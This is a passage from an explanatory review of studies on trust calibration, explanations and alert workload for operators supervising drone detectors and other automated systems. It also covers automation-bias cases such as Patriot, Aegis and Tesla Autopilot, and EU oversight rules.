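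### Showing people how a skin classifier fails

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people judge a network better if they know its limits. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 418 British adults, who each assessed an AI system's output on 15 pictures of skin lesions. The screen showed a melanoma score, a heat map and a "reliability score", which measured how closely the network's internal response to a picture matched its responses to training pictures.

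Before the task, the researchers briefed five groups differently. One group saw no example outputs, another saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the output greatly.

The clearest effect of this last briefing was to raise trust, though the researchers had expected it to produce the best-calibrated trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group that knew about the distortions rated its trust in individual outputs at 73 on average, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples. The group that saw the same kinds of example without the distortions did not differ significantly from either, so the warning may not have caused the whole increase. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the briefings made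 no significant difference once the researchers accounted for prior attitudes and knowledge.

Higher trust isn't necessarily worse. In all five groups, average trust in individual outputs was close to the share of outputs that were correct, but Ventura and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence.

The researchers conclude that the pictures people saw mattered more than the briefing. Each participant saw one of five sets of pictures, and the researchers measured calibration as the distance between participants' ratings and a benchmark, such as the accuracy of the outputs in their set. For trust in individual outputs, the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in this distance on average, and the briefing added about 3 per cent. But the way calibration was measured may account for much of that contrast. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose set was 70 per cent accurate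 would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose set was 50 per cent accurate would be off by 20 points. The set would then explain all the variation, even if nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6 per cent of the variation and the briefing added 5.

Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. This is weak evidence against learning, because participants never found out which outputs were correct and the researchers could not reliably fit their statistical models of calibration over time.

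The distortions in the briefing resemble those a drone operator has to worry about, because a drone's images also blur, rotate and change exposure. But most people can recognise a person in a clear photograph far better than they can recognise a melanoma, so an operator is better able to check the network. The participants also had no other task, and every picture showed a lesion, so the study couldn't test whether a briefing makes people search for something the network missed. Most importantly, the study recorded ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show that operators who know a detector's limits will accept more false detections. It is still a reason to test a briefing before relying on it.

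### Detecting misplaced reliance from a person's choices

A briefing before take-off may be far from an operator's mind when fog arrives an hour later. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose a prompt that appears only when her choices suggest too much or too little trust. They call it a *trust calibration cue*. Their method works as follows:

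1. Estimate the probability that the system will do the next task correctly, P_auto, and the probability that the person will, P_man.
2. Observe whether she gives the task to the system or does it herself. The method assumes that she chooses whichever she believes is more likely to succeed.
3. Compare her choice with the estimates. If she uses the system although P_man is higher, the method counts this as over-trust. If she does the task herself although P_auto is higher, it counts as under-trust.
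4. Show a cue if the mismatch recurs. In their first experiment, the cue appeared when she chose the weaker system for the current task and had also done so in at least one of the previous two.

For example, if the system has a 50 per cent chance of success and the person has an 80 per cent chance, she gets no cue after choosing the system once. The cue appears if she does the next task herself and then chooses the system again.

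The method doesn't need a trust questionnaire, which would interrupt the work. It also addresses a problem with learning from experience, since someone who always relies on the system may never see evidence that she could do better herself.

### Potholes in a thunderstorm

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either chose automatic inspection or examined the picture themselves. They had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints, and the researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10 seconds.

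Automatic inspection was 90 per cent reliable at the first six checkpoints of the main task. Then a thunderstorm darkened the view, and reliability fell to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed the current reliability throughout, and participants had read that people inspected correctly about 75 per cent of the time, so they had the information they needed to switch to manual inspection in the storm.

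One group received no cues. Each of the others received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after a participant chose automatic inspection. Of the 194 participants, 78 flew off course and ran out of time, which left 18 to 29 in each group.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct reports, storm | Sensitivity (d′), storm |
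|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% | 0.54 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% | 0.92 |

The storm figures cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints. Sensitivity measures how well the final reports distinguished damaged roads from intact ones, and 0 means no better than chance.

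Without cues, people did not significantly change their behaviour in the storm, despite the thunder and the reliability indicator. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more roads themselves than they had in good weather. But in the storm, only the group given the written message differed significantly from the group without cues, in both manual inspections and sensitivity. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because the word "choice" pointed people to the decision they could change. Differences in the share of correct reports were not significant.

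People's own inspections in the storm were right about 88 per cent of the time, while automatic ones were 50 per cent reliable. With cues, people did 63 per cent of inspections themselves, so about 74 per cent of reports should have been correct, close to the 72 per cent observed. Without cues, the same calculation gives 58 per cent, and the observed figure was 60. The improvement therefore seems to come from people doing more inspections themselves. There is no sign that they became better at noticing wrong automatic reports, which an operator must do when she disagrees with a detection.

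The experiment also doesn't show whether people understood the change in reliability or just obeyed the message. The students in Holbrook and colleagues' study often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. To separate understanding from obedience, researchers could show some messages at the wrong time and measure how many people ignored them.

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) reports two further experiments with simulated drones. In one, a pothole task alternated between conditions that encouraged over-trust and under-trust. In the other, people shared the continuous navigation of a semi-autonomous drone with its software. Okamura concludes that the method worked in both, so it is not limited to a single drop in reliability or to separate inspections. But participants who simply obeyed the cues would also have done well in either task if the cues were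 right.

Prompting people only when necessary may also save effort. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring reliability information can increase workload. It describes a later method, Pred-RC, that also chooses when to show this information, by predicting whether the person will rely on the system if the information is shown and if it is not.

### Where the reliability estimate comes from

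The method depends on a sound estimate of the system's current reliability. In the pothole experiment, the researchers set that reliability themselves. They assumed that people would do better than the system in the storm because earlier research had found that people recognise degraded images better than networks do, and the participants' results confirmed the assumption. Okamura and Yamada say that a model for estimating the two probabilities is beyond the scope of their paper, but they suggest calculating the system's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and the person's from the task and conditions or from practice runs.

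A search team can measure how well an operator does in practice. It is harder to estimate how reliable the detector is over unfamiliar ground, because its confidence scores may stay high when conditions change. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that directly assessing calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

A wrong estimate can make the cue harmful. Suppose smoke has cut a system's reliability from 90 to 50 per cent, but the software still uses the old figure. An operator who is right 85 per cent of the time sensibly does the work herself. The software wrongly classifies this as under-trust and prompts her to use the system. If she follows the prompt, her accuracy falls from 85 to 50 per cent.

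Even a correct estimate can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In the invented search, where 5 per cent of scenes contain a person, the operator classifies about 94 per cent of scenes correctly and the working network 90 per cent. A blind network that never reports anyone is right 95 per cent of the time. The method would therefore lead her to rely on the blind network rather than the working one.

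The team could fix this by comparing expected harm instead of accuracy. If a miss counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm over 1,000 scenes is about 600 for the working network, 1,050 for the operator and 5,000 for the blind network. Okamura discusses a similar extension based on expected utility. The team would still need separate estimates of misses and false alarms in the current conditions.

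Even then, the operator would learn from the cue only who does better on average, not whether the network is right about the shape on the screen.

### Training instead of explanations

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both consider explainability important for the responsible use of AI-enabled weapons. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that this view overstates how much explanations help people who use these systems in combat. In his view, these users need to predict when a system will work and when it won't, and they can learn this through testing, training and long familiarity without knowing why it produced a particular output.

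Many autonomous weapons already work this way. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on a radar station's radio signals. Its user needs to know when it may hit the wrong object, but not how its circuits work.

Wood accepts that explanations help designers find faults and help troubleshooters after something has gone wrong, but nobody is there to read them during an unsupervised mission. When there is a supervisor, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. Explanations can also be uninformative. In one example Wood cites, an image network produced nearly identical heat maps for the evidence that a dog was a Siberian husky and the evidence that it was a transverse flute.

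He also fears that explanations could weaken training. Commanders might assume that someone trained on one system can operate another as long as the new one provides explanations, or they might treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. This is plausible, but he offers no study showing that it has happened in military units.

Wood prefers to think of the person overseeing a drone as a handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind, but she has trained with it and knows when it is likely to misbehave. Similarly, Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including a search for food and an interest in something disgusting to roll in. A written guide to them would not help a stranger much, because a stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

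The comparison has limits because Buddy's owner sees the food a moment later and learns whether he read the sniffing correctly, while a drone operator often gets no such feedback. She could spend a hundred hours with a detector without learning when it misses people. The detector can also display its usual box and score in a strange place, where a dog might behave differently. Familiarity could still teach an operator a great deal if her training included known targets and immediate feedback.

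Wood also blames poor teamwork between people and machines for the *Vincennes* disaster, and quotes an account that attributes it to overconfidence in the combat system and a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues instead say the crew wrongly overrode the system, so the disaster is weak evidence for any one remedy.

Other defence research supports part of Wood's position. In a report quoted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) considers current explanation techniques useful mainly for development and calls for more research on whether they help users. That leaves open whether training would help more. The Australian Army Research Centre says there is no evidence yet that vision AI reduces soldiers' errors or improves their ethical decisions, partly because so few people have tested it. Wood's argument is mostly conceptual. Testing it directly would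 require comparing operators with equal practice time, some with explanations and some without, in conditions that include failures they haven't seen before.

### When conditions leave the tested range

An operator can't tell from test results alone when conditions have moved beyond those tested. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of people by day and none at dusk. If one in twenty people in the test images appeared at dusk, its overall detection rate would be about 90 per cent, and an operator who knew only that figure would have no warning of the failure. Separate results for day and dusk would help her, but if nobody tested the detector in snow, she couldn't learn how it performs there from even a detailed report. A good test record can also make people less careful when it doesn't apply, since the West Point cadets deferred more to a system described as well tested, although its advice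 was no better.

Wood concedes that training can't cover every scenario, viewing angle and type of weather, but says a good handler recognises situations in which the system may behave unpredictably. An operator can spot smoke or snow if she knows that they matter. She is less likely to notice that the camera is gradually losing focus, or that the drone is high enough for people to appear a few pixels smaller than in the tests.

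This objection doesn't restore the case for explaining single outputs. A heat map centred on a rock looks much the same whether or not the detector was tested on that kind of ground, so the operator needs a separate check on the conditions. If the tests covered heights from 30 to 60 metres and light above a certain level, the drone can compare readings from its altimeter and a light meter with those limits and warn her when it crosses one.

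Simple limits won't catch a change that nobody thought to measure. One way to look for such changes is the reliability score used in the skin-lesion study. In one case, the network gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, meaning the picture was unlike those it had learned from. A detector could run a similar comparison on each frame. But a network can classify an unfamiliar picture correctly or misidentify a familiar-looking rock. Every group in the study saw the reliability score, so the results don't show whether it helped anyone.

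Known limits could also provide some of the information that a trust calibration cue lacks. If a detector found nobody in tests below a certain light level, the software could display a warning when the light meter reads below that level, such as "This detector missed everyone in tests when it was this dark. Search the video yourself." The operator can check this against the meter and the test report. Over snow, where nobody has tested the detector, the software has no reliability figure to compare with the operator's. It can only display "Not tested over snow", and the team would have to fly the drone over a colleague lying in the snow to find out whether the detector can detect him.

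## What changes with many drones, little time and real missions?

A test flight over a colleague in the snow takes a few minutes, and so does circling a doubtful shape. An operator with one drone can often spare the time. If she has six drones, other alerts keep arriving while she checks, and she may have to judge most of them from a single look.

### How many alerts can one person handle?

The invented network from the earlier examples reports a person, rightly or wrongly, in 14 per cent of scenes. If each drone films a new scene every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, one drone raises about 25 alerts an hour and six raise about 151, which leaves the operator 24 seconds for each. *Psych-Occlusion* estimated that a person needs 18 seconds to scan a scene of 2,500 square metres. If the operator spends that long on each alert, she will spend 45 minutes of every hour checking alerts from six drones.

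The other 15 minutes are less of a reserve than they seem, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, there is a 53 per cent chance that another will come in during the 18 seconds she spends on one. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time an alert waits before she opens it:

wait = b × s ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

Here s is the time she needs for each alert, and b is the share of her time that alerts take up. For six drones, b is 0.756 and the average wait is 28 seconds.

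| Drones | Alerts per hour | Seconds available for each | Average wait before she opens an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 143 | 1 s |
| 3 | 76 | 48 | 5 s |
| 6 | 151 | 24 | 28 s |
| 7 | 176 | 20 | 67 s |
| 8 | 202 | 18 | grows without limit |

Adding a seventh drone more than doubles the wait, and with eight the operator never catches up. In 28 seconds, a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 140 metres, so she probably won't be able to see the shape unless the drone has stopped or the system has saved the picture. If smoke or snow made this network perform like the domain-shifted one, which reports a person in about 40 per cent of scenes, she could handle only two drones.

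This assumes that she has no other work. Real detectors can also be much noisier. The network that Gotovac and colleagues tested in the mountains drew 398 boxes on 203 photographs. If six drones each took one such photograph every 20 seconds, the network would draw about 2,100 boxes an hour, or one every 1.7 seconds.

Participants in the search simulation run by Barr and colleagues thought they could manage about seven drones on average. In earlier research that the paper cites, however, operators worked effectively with two drones when the control tasks were extensive, and even experienced operators had difficulty with three or more in complex settings. The workload depends on how often each drone needs attention and for how long, so neither number is a general limit.

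### Explaining several drones at once

Explanations take time to read, and two drones may produce them at the same moment. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with an interface that showed four drones on a map beside their video feeds. In the first version, when a drone changed its behaviour, the interface opened a box describing the event, the drone's response, the reason, and details such as its new speed and altitude. The researchers showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students from a course on drone software, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

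The researchers then made four changes:

- A short label beside the drone's symbol on the map pairs the event with the action, such as mist with flying lower and slower.
- The explanation box includes the video frames behind the detection, so the operator doesn't have to look for them elsewhere on the screen.
- The box opens only when the system's confidence is low. Otherwise, a coloured border around the drone's status panel shows that it is acting on its own.
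- If a drone needs manual control, a text message and a picture of a hand controller blink.

In a test of the new version, 78 online workers with no drone experience each watched one of five recordings, about 90 seconds long, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. With short explanations, 64 per cent of the online workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. This is weak evidence for short explanations, because a difference of 16 percentage points could easily have been chance even if all 78 workers had watched one of these two recordings.

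The two groups also differed in what they noticed. Of those given short explanations, 88 per cent fully understood that a drone had detected a person. Of those given detailed ones, 87 per cent noticed the report of mist, but only 25 per cent recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking. The extra detail may have drawn attention to the mist report, which was less important and also false.

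People checked less when more was happening. With a single event, just over 80 per cent of the workers looked at the video feed to check it, or said they wanted to. With two events, only about 20 per cent looked at both feeds.

In another recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. The workers described 23 per cent of the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted the false detection. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this, because nobody watched the drones without explanations. The video may also have contributed, since ten of the 15 comments about objects being hard to recognise in it came from workers who had watched this recording.

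The case for graphics has a similar gap, because no participant was shown the request for manual control without blinking. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the blinking request and said they would have taken over. A blinking symbol probably attracts attention, but with six drones, several might blink at once.

Hiding the details when confidence is high saves reading time but gives the operator less evidence for spotting a confident mistake. Only two of the seven experienced participants noticed one such mistake, a false report of mist in the recording with short explanations. A safer version would keep the label short but always include the picture, because the operator needs it to check the claim.

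The researchers also recommend limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average, no matter how many events they had seen. But they answered from memory, and an operator with the text still on her screen may be able to use more.

### What the operator needs to know about a group

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 specialists what explanations a swarm should provide. The paper defines a swarm as a group of robots that exchange information and reach decisions together, rather than each carrying out its own plan. The specialists imagined drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in the other, it failed to find everyone. The specialists suggested explanations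 for each failure and wrote down the questions they would ask.

| Topic | Times in explanations | Times in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the drones | 24 | 18 |
| Route | 22 | 14 |
| Communication between drones | 19 | 6 |
| Sensors and other hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Allocation of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

Questions about agreement included how many drones had detected a casualty and which of the casualty's features they agreed on. The answers could help an operator, but drones that run the same network and view a rock from the same side may all mistake it for a casualty. A display that reads "9 of 10 drones agree" should therefore also show whether the drones used different sensors or viewing angles.

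The counts reflect what came to mind for researchers and developers looking for the cause of a failure. None of them took part as an operator in a live search. A rescuer may not care how the engineers chose the size of the swarm. The drones in the search simulation also sweep separate strips, so an operator there would rarely ask how they reached agreement.

The specialists also worried about time. One warned that reading an explanation in an emergency could distract the operator and delay her reaction. Others pointed out that an explanation may be out of date by the time she reads it, because drones lose contact or move on. One said it may be better not to show the explanation in that case. A simple safeguard would be to add a time stamp, such as "person detected 40 seconds ago", so that she knows the person may have moved.

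An alert also has to make clear what its score refers to. In a search for a missing man, a score of 0.97 beside the word "person" refers only to whether the shape is a person, who could be a jogger. If this isn't clear, a hurried operator could read the score as the chance that the drone has found the missing man. She also needs his description, such as "wearing black", next to the picture so that she can compare them.

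### Software that suggests the next task

An operator with a long queue has to decide both what to do first and whether each detection is right. Barr and colleagues built a program that advises her on what to do first. It may suggest that she open a particular alert, free a drone that seems to be stuck, or change a detection threshold. It doesn't give a second opinion on whether a shape is a person.

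The program learned from recordings of people doing the search without advice. The researchers altered some of the recorded actions and simulated what followed to create about 1,000 artificial searches. A model trained on these searches estimates how much each possible action would help during the rest of the mission. The program repeatedly ranks the available actions and displays up to three, which the operator can ignore.

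The main experiment apparently had about 20 participants. Each person completed two 20-minute searches with the program and two without it, and half started with the program. With its advice, people found 20 per cent more targets (p = 0.04) and the drones scanned 26.2 per cent more of the area (p = 0.002). Workload ratings were almost the same, at 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. People changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times with advice and 2.25 times without.

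The evidence for more targets is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for an improvement. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The evidence for the result on scanned area is much stronger.

The larger area could also explain the whole gain in targets. If the drones scanned 26 per cent more ground and people found 20 per cent more targets, people found slightly fewer targets per square metre. These results don't suggest that people became better at judging detections. The program seems to have helped by keeping the drones moving, and it may still be worth having, since a search succeeds by finding people.

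How the advice was displayed also mattered. In an early version, advice and drone alerts had separate tabs, and operators felt so pressed to respond to the alerts that they often missed the advice. A later version put both in one list, in different colours.

The program inherits some of the network's weaknesses. When two suggestions have the same estimated benefit, it favours the alert with the higher confidence score, which may be unreliable in snow. It also can't read the intelligence messages sent to the operator during the mission, so she should be ready to ignore its ranking if, for example, a witness reports seeing the missing group by the lake.

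### When the operator does not answer

Some alerts will go unanswered, so a team has to decide in advance what the drone does then. In their design for an emergency-response system, Cleland-Huang and colleagues give each detection a reliability score as well as a confidence score. The reliability score accounts for noise in the image and for differences between current conditions and the training data. If reliability is low, the system follows these steps:

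1. The drone sends an alert and requests help.
2. If the operator is available, she looks at the video and confirms or rejects the sighting.
3. If she doesn't respond within a set time, the system records her failure to respond, and the decision reverts to the drone.

The last step keeps the mission going, but the drone requested help because its detection was unreliable, and the detection is still unreliable if the operator doesn't answer. The log entry could also mislead an investigator. An operator with 151 alerts an hour may leave one unanswered because she is busy with another, so the log should show how many alerts were open at the time.

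The two-threshold search drone instead waits after a high-confidence alert, however long the operator takes. This protects a likely find but uses up search time. If every alert in the six-drone example stopped the drone until the operator had dealt with it, each alert would take about 46 seconds, including the wait. Each drone could then hover for up to 19 minutes of every hour. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a hovering drone raises no new alerts.

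The best default when an operator does not answer depends on how much harm an error would do. A search drone can save the picture and position and fly on, so the operator can return to the spot later, although a moving person may have left by then. If the next step is hard to undo, such as dropping a heavy package near people, the drone should wait until someone approves it. The system should not record silence as approval in either case.

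Cleland-Huang and colleagues also propose a filter to limit the number of alerts. Essential alerts always appear. Others have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only if there is room below a set maximum. Both the operator and the software can change the priorities during the mission. The filter protects the operator's attention, but it also prevents her from disagreeing with the detections it hides. A filter for a search would need to keep hidden alerts in a list that someone can review later.

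### When the drone and the operator keep reversing each other

A drone can undo an operator's command a moment after she gives it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone that flies close to a river to film the bank. Sunlight reflected from the water makes its altitude readings jump, and a safety function starts to land it in the river. The operator orders it to climb. Once it is flying itself again, the readings jump again and it starts to descend. The researchers call this a tug-of-war and warn that the drone will often win because it reacts faster.

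Their simple solution is to have the system detect such repeated reversals and then restrict the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it. This ends the cycle in her favour, which is right at the river because she can see that the drone is above water. It would be wrong if she were ordering the drone towards a power line she hadn't noticed. The rule therefore works best if the drone first moves to a state that is safe whoever is right, such as hovering at a height known to be clear of obstacles.

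Detections can cause a slower version of the same conflict. The operator rejects an alert because the object is a rock, but the network raises the alert again when the drone passes five minutes later. If she has to reject it four times, she loses over a minute and probably some patience with the next alert. The system could store the rejected position and suppress further alerts there unless something changes, such as the shape moving or a thermal camera detecting heat. But if she was wrong the first time, this would also suppress the alerts that could have corrected her. A team might therefore send the second alert for the same spot to someone else.

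These rules are engineers' proposals, presented without user tests. An experiment would have to measure how many people each rule helps to find and how many mistakes it leaves uncorrected.

### What firefighters say about drones

*Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues) draws on interviews and field trials in Thailand. Firefighters there often preferred to get their information from a dedicated drone pilot rather than directly from an autonomous drone. One coordinator explained that the automatic alerts could be ambiguous, so his team waited for the pilot to confirm them before acting.

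In the trials, several firefighters found the drone's lights easy to interpret but said spoken messages added to the confusion. One preferred a call from a human operator because an automated message might leave out something crucial. An operator can also answer questions, such as whether a person at a window is moving.

These comments explain why a crew may ignore a correct alert, but they don't show that crews do better with a pilot. The paper doesn't report how many firefighters held each view or compare decisions made with and without a pilot. A pilot who looks at the video adds a second judgement, but if the pilot only reads out the label "person", the crew may rely on a false detection more than if it came straight from the machine, because they trust the pilot.

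Boonyard and colleagues recommend a dashboard with a "trust meter" that shows the system's confidence in its data, and a countdown to when someone must take over. The countdown would help an operator choose between two drones that need urgent attention. The meter, like any confidence score, could mislead in unfamiliar conditions.

### Patriot, Aegis and Autopilot

Investigators have studied failures of supervision more thoroughly in other automated systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems, neither of which is a drone with a perception network. Operators of the Army's Patriot followed the machine when it was wrong, whereas the harm with the Navy's Aegis came from a bias against the machine.

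The report attributes the contrast to the two organisations. Training, procedures and doctrine can lead people to favour the machine or their own judgement before any disagreement arises. A rescue service influences its operators in a similar way if it tells them to send a team to every alert, or criticises them for each wasted trip. However, the two systems and services differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the harm came from policy. The report also notes that accidents can still happen, especially under stress, even when efforts to reduce automation bias succeed.

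Its account of Tesla's Autopilot is closer to the drone operator's problem, because Autopilot has to recognise what is in front of the car while a driver supervises. In 2016, in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's then president had tried the system and praised its performance, but also admitted that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

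The American road-safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The following April, the regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

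Crash reports leave out the accidents that drivers prevented by noticing an error, so they can't show how often supervision succeeds. But they show that some people stop watching a system that usually works, even when their own lives depend on it. A drone operator is in no physical danger and has more than one vehicle to watch.

Experience with one system can also mislead people about another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite a study in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. They add that car makers send written notes with updates but don't test whether drivers have understood them. A drone team faces the same problem when a supplier replaces the network. An operator who has learned that the old version confuses warm rocks with people may not know what mistakes the new one makes, so she should repeat the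 flights over known targets before relying on it.

### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Whether the article covers a particular search drone depends on how the Act classifies the drone's use, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

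Article 14 doesn't require heat maps or any other kind of explanation, and it sets no minimum for how many wrong detections an operator must catch. A supplier could therefore provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether operators notice the network's mistakes.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. For an operator with 24 seconds per alert, the right amount of detail may be an enlarged picture and a few words.
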